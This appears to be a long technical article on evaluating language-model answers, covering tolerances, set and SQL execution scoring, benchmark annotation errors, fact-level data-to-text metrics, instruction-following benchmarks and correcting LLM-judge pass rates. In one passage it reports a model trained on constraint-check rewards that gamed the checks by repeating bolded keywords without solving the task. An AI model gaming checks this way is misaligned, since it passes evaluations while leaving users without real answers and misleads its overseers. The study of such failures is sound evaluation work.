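|candidate − reference| ≤ t × |reference|

With t = 0.01, the program accepts "about 3.99 degrees" for a reference of 3.97, because the two differ by 0.5%. But 1938 and 1928 also differ by 0.5%, so the same rule accepts 1938 for the discovery of penicillin, which happened in 1928. Years need an exact match, while measurements need a tolerance that suits the question. A relative tolerance also allows no difference when the reference is zero. The test's makers therefore have to store a type, a unit and a tolerance with each reference number.

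Dates are easier to compare once the program has split them into year, month and day. "July 4, 1960" and "1960-07-04" then match exactly. "04/07/1960" could mean 4 July or 7 April, so the program must be set to the convention the model used. If the reference gives only a year, the program can ignore the month and day in the candidate. But if the reference gives a full date, the program shouldn't accept "1960" alone, because a year doesn't answer a question about the day.

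### Lists, tables and JSON

Suppose the question is who shared the 1945 Nobel Prize in medicine, and a model names Fleming, Florey and Waksman. The third winner was Chain. The model gave two of the three required names and one wrong name, so both its set precision (correct names / names given) and its set recall (correct names / names required) are 2/3. These scores don't change if the model lists the names in another order or puts them in a sentence. ROUGE-L does depend on the order, as this comparison with the reference "Fleming, Florey and Chain" shows:

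| Candidate | Set F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Chain, Florey and Fleming" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "Fleming, Florey and Waksman" | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The program still has to recognise "Sir Howard Florey" as "Florey", so it needs alias lists or a model for the individual names.

In a table, the meaning of a value depends on its row and column. A program can match rows by a key, such as a person's name, and then compare them cell by cell. It can similarly compare JSON, a text format with named fields, field by field. For Fleming, `{"born": 1881, "died": 1955}` and `{"died": 1955, "born": 1881}` contain the same data. `{"born": 1955, "died": 1881}` also has the same words, so its token F1 is 1.0, but both fields are wrong.

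Structured scores and text similarity can differ widely. *FindLink* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026) asked models 1,545 questions about research on digestive system cancers. The answers had to record which sources supported a conclusion and what evidence was missing. One score compared this content with the reference, while BERTScore measured how similar the texts were. A language-model judge also rated the answers to 120 of the questions on a scale from 0 to 5.

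| Model | BERTScore | Structured content | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.5 | 28.6 | 2.93 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73.3 | 26.1 | 3.60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the benchmark | 80.7 | 68.0 | 3.68 |

Gemini's BERTScore is slightly higher than the trained Qwen model's, but Qwen's structured score is more than twice Gemini's. Part of that gap probably comes from Qwen's training on 8,737 similar questions, which taught it what the fields should contain. The judge rated GPT-5.4-mini almost as highly as Qwen, so a low structured score can also mean that a reasonable answer didn't fit the expected form.

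### Database queries

Some systems answer a question by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and running it. Suppose a table called "people" lists Ann, aged 33, Ben, aged 34, and Cara, aged 35. The question asks who is over 34, and the first query below is the reference:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| `SELECT name FROM people WHERE age > 34` | Cara |
| `SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 35` | Cara |
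| `SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34` | Ben, Cara |

The second query is correct, because "over 34" and "at least 35" mean the same thing for whole numbers. The third differs from the reference by one character and wrongly includes Ben. Exact match as defined for *SQuAD* deletes punctuation, including ">" and ">=", so it incorrectly rejects the second query and accepts the third as identical to the reference.

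The usual measure is execution accuracy. A program runs the candidate query and the reference query on the same database and marks the candidate correct if the results match. A candidate worded differently from the reference can therefore still pass, but the measure has three weaknesses.

#### Accidental matches

If nobody in the table is 34, all three queries return the same names and the wrong one passes. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, reduced this risk by running queries on several databases. They made an average of 94 altered versions of each reference query, for example by changing ">=" to ">" or dropping a condition. They then generated random databases and kept each one on which a reference query and an altered version returned different results for the first time. A single database failed to distinguish 5% of the altered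 queries from their references, compared with less than 1% for the full procedure.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) went further by using a solver to search for a small database on which the two queries give different results. On 1,533 questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark, this check lowered the accuracy scores of ten systems by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the leading system dropped from first to third.

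Most of that fall came from errors in the reference queries. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the leading system's queries that the solver had distinguished from the reference. The reference query was wrong in more than half of these cases, the system's query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. If the sample is typical, the system's own errors account for only about 3 of the 12.5 points it lost.

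#### Ambiguous questions and wrong references

One of the ambiguous questions asks how many male patients "underwent testing" in certain years and had a particular diagnosis. One query counted each patient once, and the other counted each patient once per examination. Both returned 2 on BIRD's database, but their results would differ if one of these patients had two examinations.

Reference queries can also be wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes a question about enrolment in grades 1 to 12 whose reference query uses the figure for "K-12", which includes kindergarten. A system that left out kindergarten could return a different school and be marked wrong.

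Such errors are common, though estimates vary. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random BIRD questions by hand. They then trained a program to estimate the error rate from disagreements between several language models and the reference.

| Source | Benchmark | Method | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu | BIRD Mini-Dev, 498 questions | Experts with an AI assistant | 52.8% |
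| Jin and Zhu | Spider 2.0-Snow, 121 questions | Experts with an AI assistant | 62.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | BIRD, 200 random questions | Manual check | 34% |
| Zhou and colleagues | BIRD, full development set | Automatic estimate | 37% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Spider, full development set | Automatic estimate | 27% |

The estimates differ partly because the studies define errors differently. Jin and Zhu also count ambiguous questions and mistakes in the background notes supplied with each question. BIRD's makers released a revised version in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found by hand.

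These errors change the rankings. Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and reran 16 systems. In six cases they also added rows to the database so that wrong queries wouldn't pass by accident. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The rankings before and after correction had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32. The small sample is unlikely to be the main reason, because the uncorrected sample ranked the systems much as the full set did (a correlation of 0.85).

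#### Agreement with experts

*ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared execution accuracy with expert verdicts on 585 queries. The two agreed on 55.9% of the queries, with a kappa of 0.26. The published statistics imply that execution accuracy rejected 255 of the 426 queries the experts accepted and accepted only 3 of the 159 the experts rejected, so it was far too strict on this sample.

The sample probably exaggerates the problem because it seems to over-represent rejected queries, where most of the disagreement lies. Only 30% of its queries passed the execution test, whereas the same systems pass 49% to 72% of the time on BIRD Mini-Dev.

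Pei and colleagues propose a different method, also called ROSE. When the results differ, a language model judges the query using only the question and the database. If it accepts the query, it is then shown the reference as possible evidence against that verdict. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, ROSE agreed with the experts on 91.8% of the queries (kappa 0.80). On BIRD Mini-Dev, GPT-5 scored 55.7% by execution accuracy, below several older systems, but 88.9% by ROSE, above all of them. The size of that gain needs a separate check, because OpenAI made both o3 and GPT-5, and none of the 585 queries the experts judged came from GPT-5.

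Running queries on more databases doesn't solve the problem of bad reference queries. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), two SQL experts judged two models' answers without seeing the automatic verdicts. Among the answers that passed on a whole set of databases, the experts judged 18% wrong for one model and 15% for the other. Among the answers that failed, they judged only 37% and 36% wrong. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends accepting any of several reference queries, which would help with ambiguous questions if someone writes a query for each reasonable reading.

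### Text written from data

A model may also have to turn data into prose, such as a short biography from a table. The table shows what the text should contain, so a metric can compare the text with the data directly. In 2019, Dhingra and colleagues introduced PARENT, which uses both the table and a reference text. An n-gram in the candidate gets credit if it occurs in the reference or if its words occur in the table. This avoids penalising a correct detail that the reference omits. In its simplest form, however, PARENT only checks whether the words appear somewhere in the table, so it can miss errors such as a birth year given as a death year.

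Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, compare individual facts instead of words. Their data consists of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, birth place, Warsaw). A language model labels each triple as correct, incorrect or omitted in the text, and lists any extra facts that the data doesn't contain. Their example has five triples and a text that says Curie was born in Krakow:

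| Fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Discovered radium | Correct |
| Born in 1867 | Correct |
| Worked on radioactivity | Correct |
| Born in Warsaw | Incorrect (the text has Krakow) |
| Died in 1934 | Omitted |
| Moved to Paris | Extra |
| Married to Pierre Curie | Extra |

The scores come from counting the labels:

- precision = correct / (correct + extra + incorrect) = 3/6 = 0.50
- recall = correct / (correct + omitted + incorrect) = 3/5 = 0.60

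Both extra facts are true, but they lower precision as much as false ones would, because XQDT measures whether the text follows the data.

To train the model, Efimov-Zhang and colleagues took matching pairs of data and text and added, removed or altered triples, so they knew the correct labels. On texts that people had scored for precision and recall, the F1 from their 8-billion-parameter version had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human F1, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.1 as a prompted judge. The advantage nearly disappeared on automatically generated texts with natural errors, where the two scored almost the same at finding specific errors (F1 of 0.69 and 0.68). Extra facts were the hardest to detect, because the model has to find them in the text instead of checking a given list. People also find them hard to identify, and annotators of a set of restaurant descriptions hardly agreed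 about which texts contained added information.

### Instructions that code can check

Users often add constraints to a question, such as a word limit or a required format. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests 25 types of constraint that a short program can verify, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. According to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), it has 541 prompts, each with at least one constraint. Researchers report the share of constraints a model obeys and the share of prompts where it obeys every constraint. The second figure can be much lower. For example, a model that independently obeys each of three constraints 90% of the time will obey all three in only 73% of answers.

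Small technical details can decide whether an answer passes. For example, a model may write the required JSON but put "Here is your answer" above it. IFEval's strict score counts this as a failure, while its loose score also checks the answer with its first or last line removed.

High scores on IFEval don't guarantee that a model follows other instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as making every Nth word French or writing two statements for every question. At the time, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these scores are out of date. The gap still shows that developers can train models to do well on a fixed list of constraints without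 teaching them to follow instructions in general.

Code can check only part of what many ordinary constraints ask for:

| Instruction | What code can check | What code can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use at most 50 words | The number of words | Whether the answer left out something essential |
| Return JSON with "name" and "year" | Whether both fields exist and "year" is a number | Whether the name and year are right |
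| Use only the attached report | Whether every citation points to the report | Whether the report supports each statement |
| Reply in French | The probable language of a long reply | The language of "Fleming, 1928", which is the same in French and English |
| Explain it to a ten-year-old | The length of words and sentences | Whether a child would understand it |

Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many real constraints have no simple test and that the ones in IFBench can seem contrived as a result. Benchmarks that cover style or content usually need a language model as a judge, and these judges make errors. According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), FollowBench uses such a judge and covers content, situation, style, format and examples. *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints on what an answer must include and constraints that apply to only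 part of it. To check the second kind, a program must first find the right part.

### Truth and obedience need separate scores

A model can obey every constraint without answering the question. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models by rewarding them for passing constraint checks. One model was asked to find the most profitable price for a flower shop, using at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted sections. It wrote the keywords in bold over and over and did no calculation. The training raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model's score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3.

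Factual errors are harder to notice when the form is right. Suppose a user asks who discovered penicillin and when, and wants only JSON with the fields "name" and "year":

| Answer | True? | Obeys the format? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"name": "Alexander Fleming", "year": 1938}` | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928" | Yes | No | 0.5 |

These answers have the same average score, but they fail in different ways. A program that expects JSON will report an error on the second answer, so someone can fix it, but will store the false year in the first without warning.

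Averages over a whole test hide the same difference. If one system's answers are true 90% of the time and follow the instructions 60% of the time, and another system has the reverse figures, both average 75%. A hospital that needs correct doses would prefer the first, even if staff had to reformat some of the answers. The average also doesn't show how many answers are both true and in the required form. For either system, that share could be anywhere from 50% to 60%, depending on how often the same answer fails both tests. An evaluator has to count those answers and report their share next to the separate scores for truth and following instructions.

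## How can a metric be checked before use, and its errors corrected?

Researchers often choose a metric because earlier papers used it. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Sixty-one used an automatic grader to decide which answers were correct, and only 14 of those compared it with human verdicts. A grader that worked elsewhere may fail on new questions or new systems. A few hundred labelled answers are often enough for a useful check:

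1. State the decision that the score has to support.
2. Draw answers at random from every system, and have people mark them correct or incorrect without seeing the metric's scores.
3. Count false acceptances and false rejections separately.
4. Choose the threshold on one half of the sample and measure the errors on the other half.
5. Edit some correct answers in controlled ways and see how the score responds.
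6. Use the error rates to correct each system's pass rate, and report its margin of error.

### The decision

A metric that agrees with people on single answers may not be enough to decide whether to release a change. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, imagines a company whose automated support assistant is scored by a judge on whether each reply resolves the customer's problem. The company cares whether the customer has to get in touch again within seven days. To release changes on the judge's score alone, it needs to know whether past changes that raised the score also reduced repeat contacts in trials with real users. Schultzberg tried such a release rule on 183 experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive. The offline scores predicted users' behaviour so weakly that the rule required a user trial for every change.

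A developer who only wants to count correct answers has a simpler task, but still needs to know whether the grader more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones.

### Two kinds of grading error

A false acceptance is a wrong answer the grader passes, and a false rejection is a correct answer it fails. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of correct answers the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Overall accuracy can hide large differences in these rates. In DIVER-QA, BEM and GPT-4o were about equally accurate, but the error counts imply a specificity of 0.68 for BEM and 0.87 for GPT-4o.

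Judges also err in different directions. For the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of errors were false acceptances, while the judge in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict.

Ilia and Aziz examined how such errors change a study's conclusions. They compared seven methods of estimating a model's confidence in its answers, using AUROC to measure how well each method gave correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. People graded four small models' answers to 100 trivia questions and 200 AmbigQA questions, half of them ambiguous. The researchers then replaced the human verdicts with those of automatic graders, which they grouped by F1 (good above 0.7, poor below 0.3). The table shows the average ranks of three of the methods on the trivia questions.

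| Model and confidence method | Rank with human verdicts | Good graders | Medium graders | Poor graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, confidence stated in words | 1 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 7B, agreement among sampled answers | 1 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen 7B, entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability) | 7 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

With poor graders, the worst method for Qwen usually ranked first or second, and its AUROC rose from 0.67 to an average of 0.96. The exact ranks are uncertain because each combination of model and question set had only 100 answers, but the best methods generally lost the most.

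Two graders with the same sensitivity can affect a method's AUROC differently. Suppose a method gives three correct answers confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three wrong ones 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so its AUROC is 1. If one grader wrongly rejects only the answer at 0.7, the AUROC stays at 1, but if another rejects only the one at 0.9, it falls to 0.75. A method that assigns confidence at random already has an AUROC of about 0.5 on average, so grading errors are unlikely to lower it much.

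Even graders with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 ranked the methods differently. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking both the grader and the final comparison against human verdicts.

### Choosing the threshold

On Llama's trivia answers, ROUGE-L was among the good graders with a threshold of 0.1 and among the medium ones with the customary 0.3. The best threshold depends on the cost of each error. Suppose a metric makes these errors on a labelled sample:

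| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections | Total cost if both cost 1 | Total cost if a false acceptance costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 5 | 17 | 65 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 40 |

A trivia test might use 0.5, and a test of medical answers 0.7.

The error rate on the answers used to choose the threshold will usually be too low, so the threshold must be tested on the other half of the sample. All answers to one question should go in the same half. Otherwise the test would reuse questions that influenced the threshold.

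### Controlled edits

A random sample may contain few near-misses, so it helps to make some. For the reference "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928", a sound metric should respond as follows:

| Edit | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938" | Reject |
| Faithful rewording | "It was found in 1928 by the bacteriologist Fleming" | Accept |
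| Rewording with a changed fact | "It was found in 1938 by the bacteriologist Fleming" | Reject |
| Harmless extra words | The reference, plus "He worked at St Mary's Hospital in London" | Accept |
| False extra detail | "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in Paris in 1928" | Reject |
| Missing fact | "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin" | Reject |

Answers with changed facts and reworded answers should have similar word overlap with the reference, as in Frias's two-by-two design. The useful result is how many edited answers have scores on the correct side of the threshold, since the average score can fall without changing any verdicts.

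Most published tests cover only some of these edits. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) introduced a factual error into every sentence of its reference summaries. ROUGE-L and BERTScore barely fell, while a claim-based score dropped sharply. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) rewrote summaries in several ways, including paraphrasing them and using less varied vocabulary, and found that UniEval and MiniCheck, a small claim checker, were the most stable. Stability alone is weak evidence that a metric works, because a metric that gave every text the same score would be perfectly stable.

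Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether scores fall steadily as errors accumulate. They took 100 long answers from Natural Questions and had a language model write five numbered versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its important facts changed. Ideally, Kendall's tau between version number and score would be −1. It was −0.86 with Llama 3.3 70B as a direct judge, and −0.94 when the same model split the answers into claims and an entailment model checked them. With five smaller open models as judges, it ranged from −0.70 to −0.81.

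This test counts damaged facts but doesn't measure whether the response still answers the question correctly. In one example, the question is from whom the United States won its independence. The first three damaged versions change dates and other details but still mention British rule, and only the last replaces it with Spanish rule. A judge that passed the first three would lose marks in this test, even though those versions still answer the question correctly.

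Gharsallah and colleagues also left out harmless additions. They cite earlier work in which empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores of MiniCheck and a similar checker, so a metric can detect false facts well and still give padded text a higher score.

### Correcting the pass rate

The two error rates can also correct a system's score. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the grader passes some of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones:

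observed pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true accuracy = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language-model judges. With a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.85 and an observed pass rate of 70%, the estimated true pass rate is 0.55 / 0.80, or 68.75%.

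The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. With the same grader, a system that is right 40% of the time gets a pass rate of 47%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 87%. The gap between their raw scores is therefore 40 points, while the true gap is 50.

A developer can also use the formula in reverse to set a release limit, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If the limit is 10% wrong answers, this grader would reject 13% of answers from a system exactly at the limit. The developer should therefore compare the observed rejection rate with 13%, allowing for sampling error.

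### Why each system needs its own error rates

Suppose a second system also has an observed pass rate of 70%, but its errors are more fluent, so the grader accepts more of them. If specificity falls to 0.70, the estimate is 0.40 / 0.65, or about 61.5%, which is seven points below the first system's. If the second system's observed pass rate were 72%, it would appear two points better than the first but would actually be about four points worse.

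Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
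| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models gave a worse result than no correction. The grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader that guesses, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction formula divides by this number, so a small value magnifies every error in the estimates. Prediction-powered inference, which the next part explains, correctly identified which model was ahead, but its interval did not contain the true lead. Fiedler advises reporting both error rates for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when the grader is poor.

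One reason for the differences is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Using one model's answers to mark the others therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the marking model. A judge given a correct reference answer relies less on its own knowledge, so the effect should be smaller.

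Studies still apply error rates measured on labelled answers to answers that nobody labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, so the correction assumes that GPT-5.4 is as reliable on such pairs as on the labelled ones. The paper calls this assumption plausible but untested.

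### How many answers to label

Rudd and colleagues give the standard formula for sample size:

n = z² × m(1 − m) / ε²

Here m is the expected rate, ε is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of about 80% with a margin of five points requires 246 answers. Estimating a specificity of 0.85 with the same margin requires 196 wrong answers. If a system is right 80% of the time, about 980 answers must be labeled to find that many wrong ones.

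A rougher estimate of specificity may still be enough to correct the pass rate, and there is a more efficient way to use the labels. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human verdicts and uses the grader only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (grader's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − grader's pass rate on the labelled answers)

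Suppose people accept 68% of 200 labelled answers. The grader accepts 71% of the same answers but 70% of 1,000 others, so the labelled sample was probably slightly easier than the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate is 68% + (70% − 71%) = 67%. A tuned version chooses the λ that minimizes the margin of error, which gives a poor grader less weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this approach gives narrower intervals than the sensitivity and specificity correction. The next table applies their formulas to the two systems in the example above, with 1,000 unlabelled answers each. The figures are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

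| Specificity | Labelled answers | Human labels alone | Sensitivity and specificity correction | Tuned prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 100 | ±9.1 | ±7.5 | ±5.8 |
| 0.85 | 200 | ±6.4 | ±5.9 | ±4.3 |
| 0.85 | 500 | ±4.1 | ±4.6 | ±3.0 |
| 0.70 | 100 | ±9.5 | ±10.9 | ±7.2 |
| 0.70 | 200 | ±6.7 | ±8.3 | ±5.2 |
| 0.70 | 500 | ±4.3 | ±6.3 | ±3.5 |

With 200 labels per system, even the best method can't reliably detect a difference of two or three points. For the second system, the sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise than averaging the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues also found the correction less precise than human labels alone for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes. But it was more precise on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences.

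Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected accuracy is 0% and their method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. At ordinary accuracies, the same number of labels can give a wider interval, such as the nearly 12 points for the first system in the table.

The older correction works better when the labelled answers are not a random sample. If a developer deliberately labels many wrong answers, the human pass rate will be too low, and prediction-powered inference will keep some of that bias. Lee and colleagues show that the older correction remains valid as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results make that assumption risky for a new system, so it is safer to label a fresh random sample from each system and use prediction-powered inference.

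### Matching measures to answers

In the table below, a metric with "very low" cost needs only ordinary code, "low" a small model, "medium" about one call to a large language model per answer, and "high" many calls or searches. These costs can differ greatly. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, MiniCheck matched GPT-4's accuracy on one benchmark at about 1/400 of the cost.

| Type of answer | Suitable measure | Main blind spot | Relative cost |
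|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Match against a list of aliases | Correct names missing from the list | Very low |
| Number or date | Comparison of parsed values, with a suitable tolerance | Wrong or ambiguous references | Very low |
| List | Set precision and recall | Correct items missing from the reference | Very low |
| Short phrase | Classifier trained on answer equivalence, such as BEM | Invented details added to a correct answer | Low |
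| Sentence with one or two facts | Language-model judge that sees the question and reference | Faulty references and fluent errors | Medium |
| Answer based on a supplied document | Entailment model or small claim checker, plus a check that it answers the question | Padding that raises the score | Low to medium |
| Long explanation | Claim checking for precision and a weighted list of facts for recall | True claims that the search can't confirm, and facts missing from the list | High |
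| Research report | Claim checking with repeated searches and an expert audit | Plausible errors that both checker and expert miss | Very high |
| Database query | Running it on several databases, with a judge for mismatches | Faulty reference queries | Low to medium |
| Linked dates, quantities or rankings | Rules or a solver | Statements that are consistent but false | Very low once in formal language |
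| Required format or length | Code | Whether the content is true | Very low |
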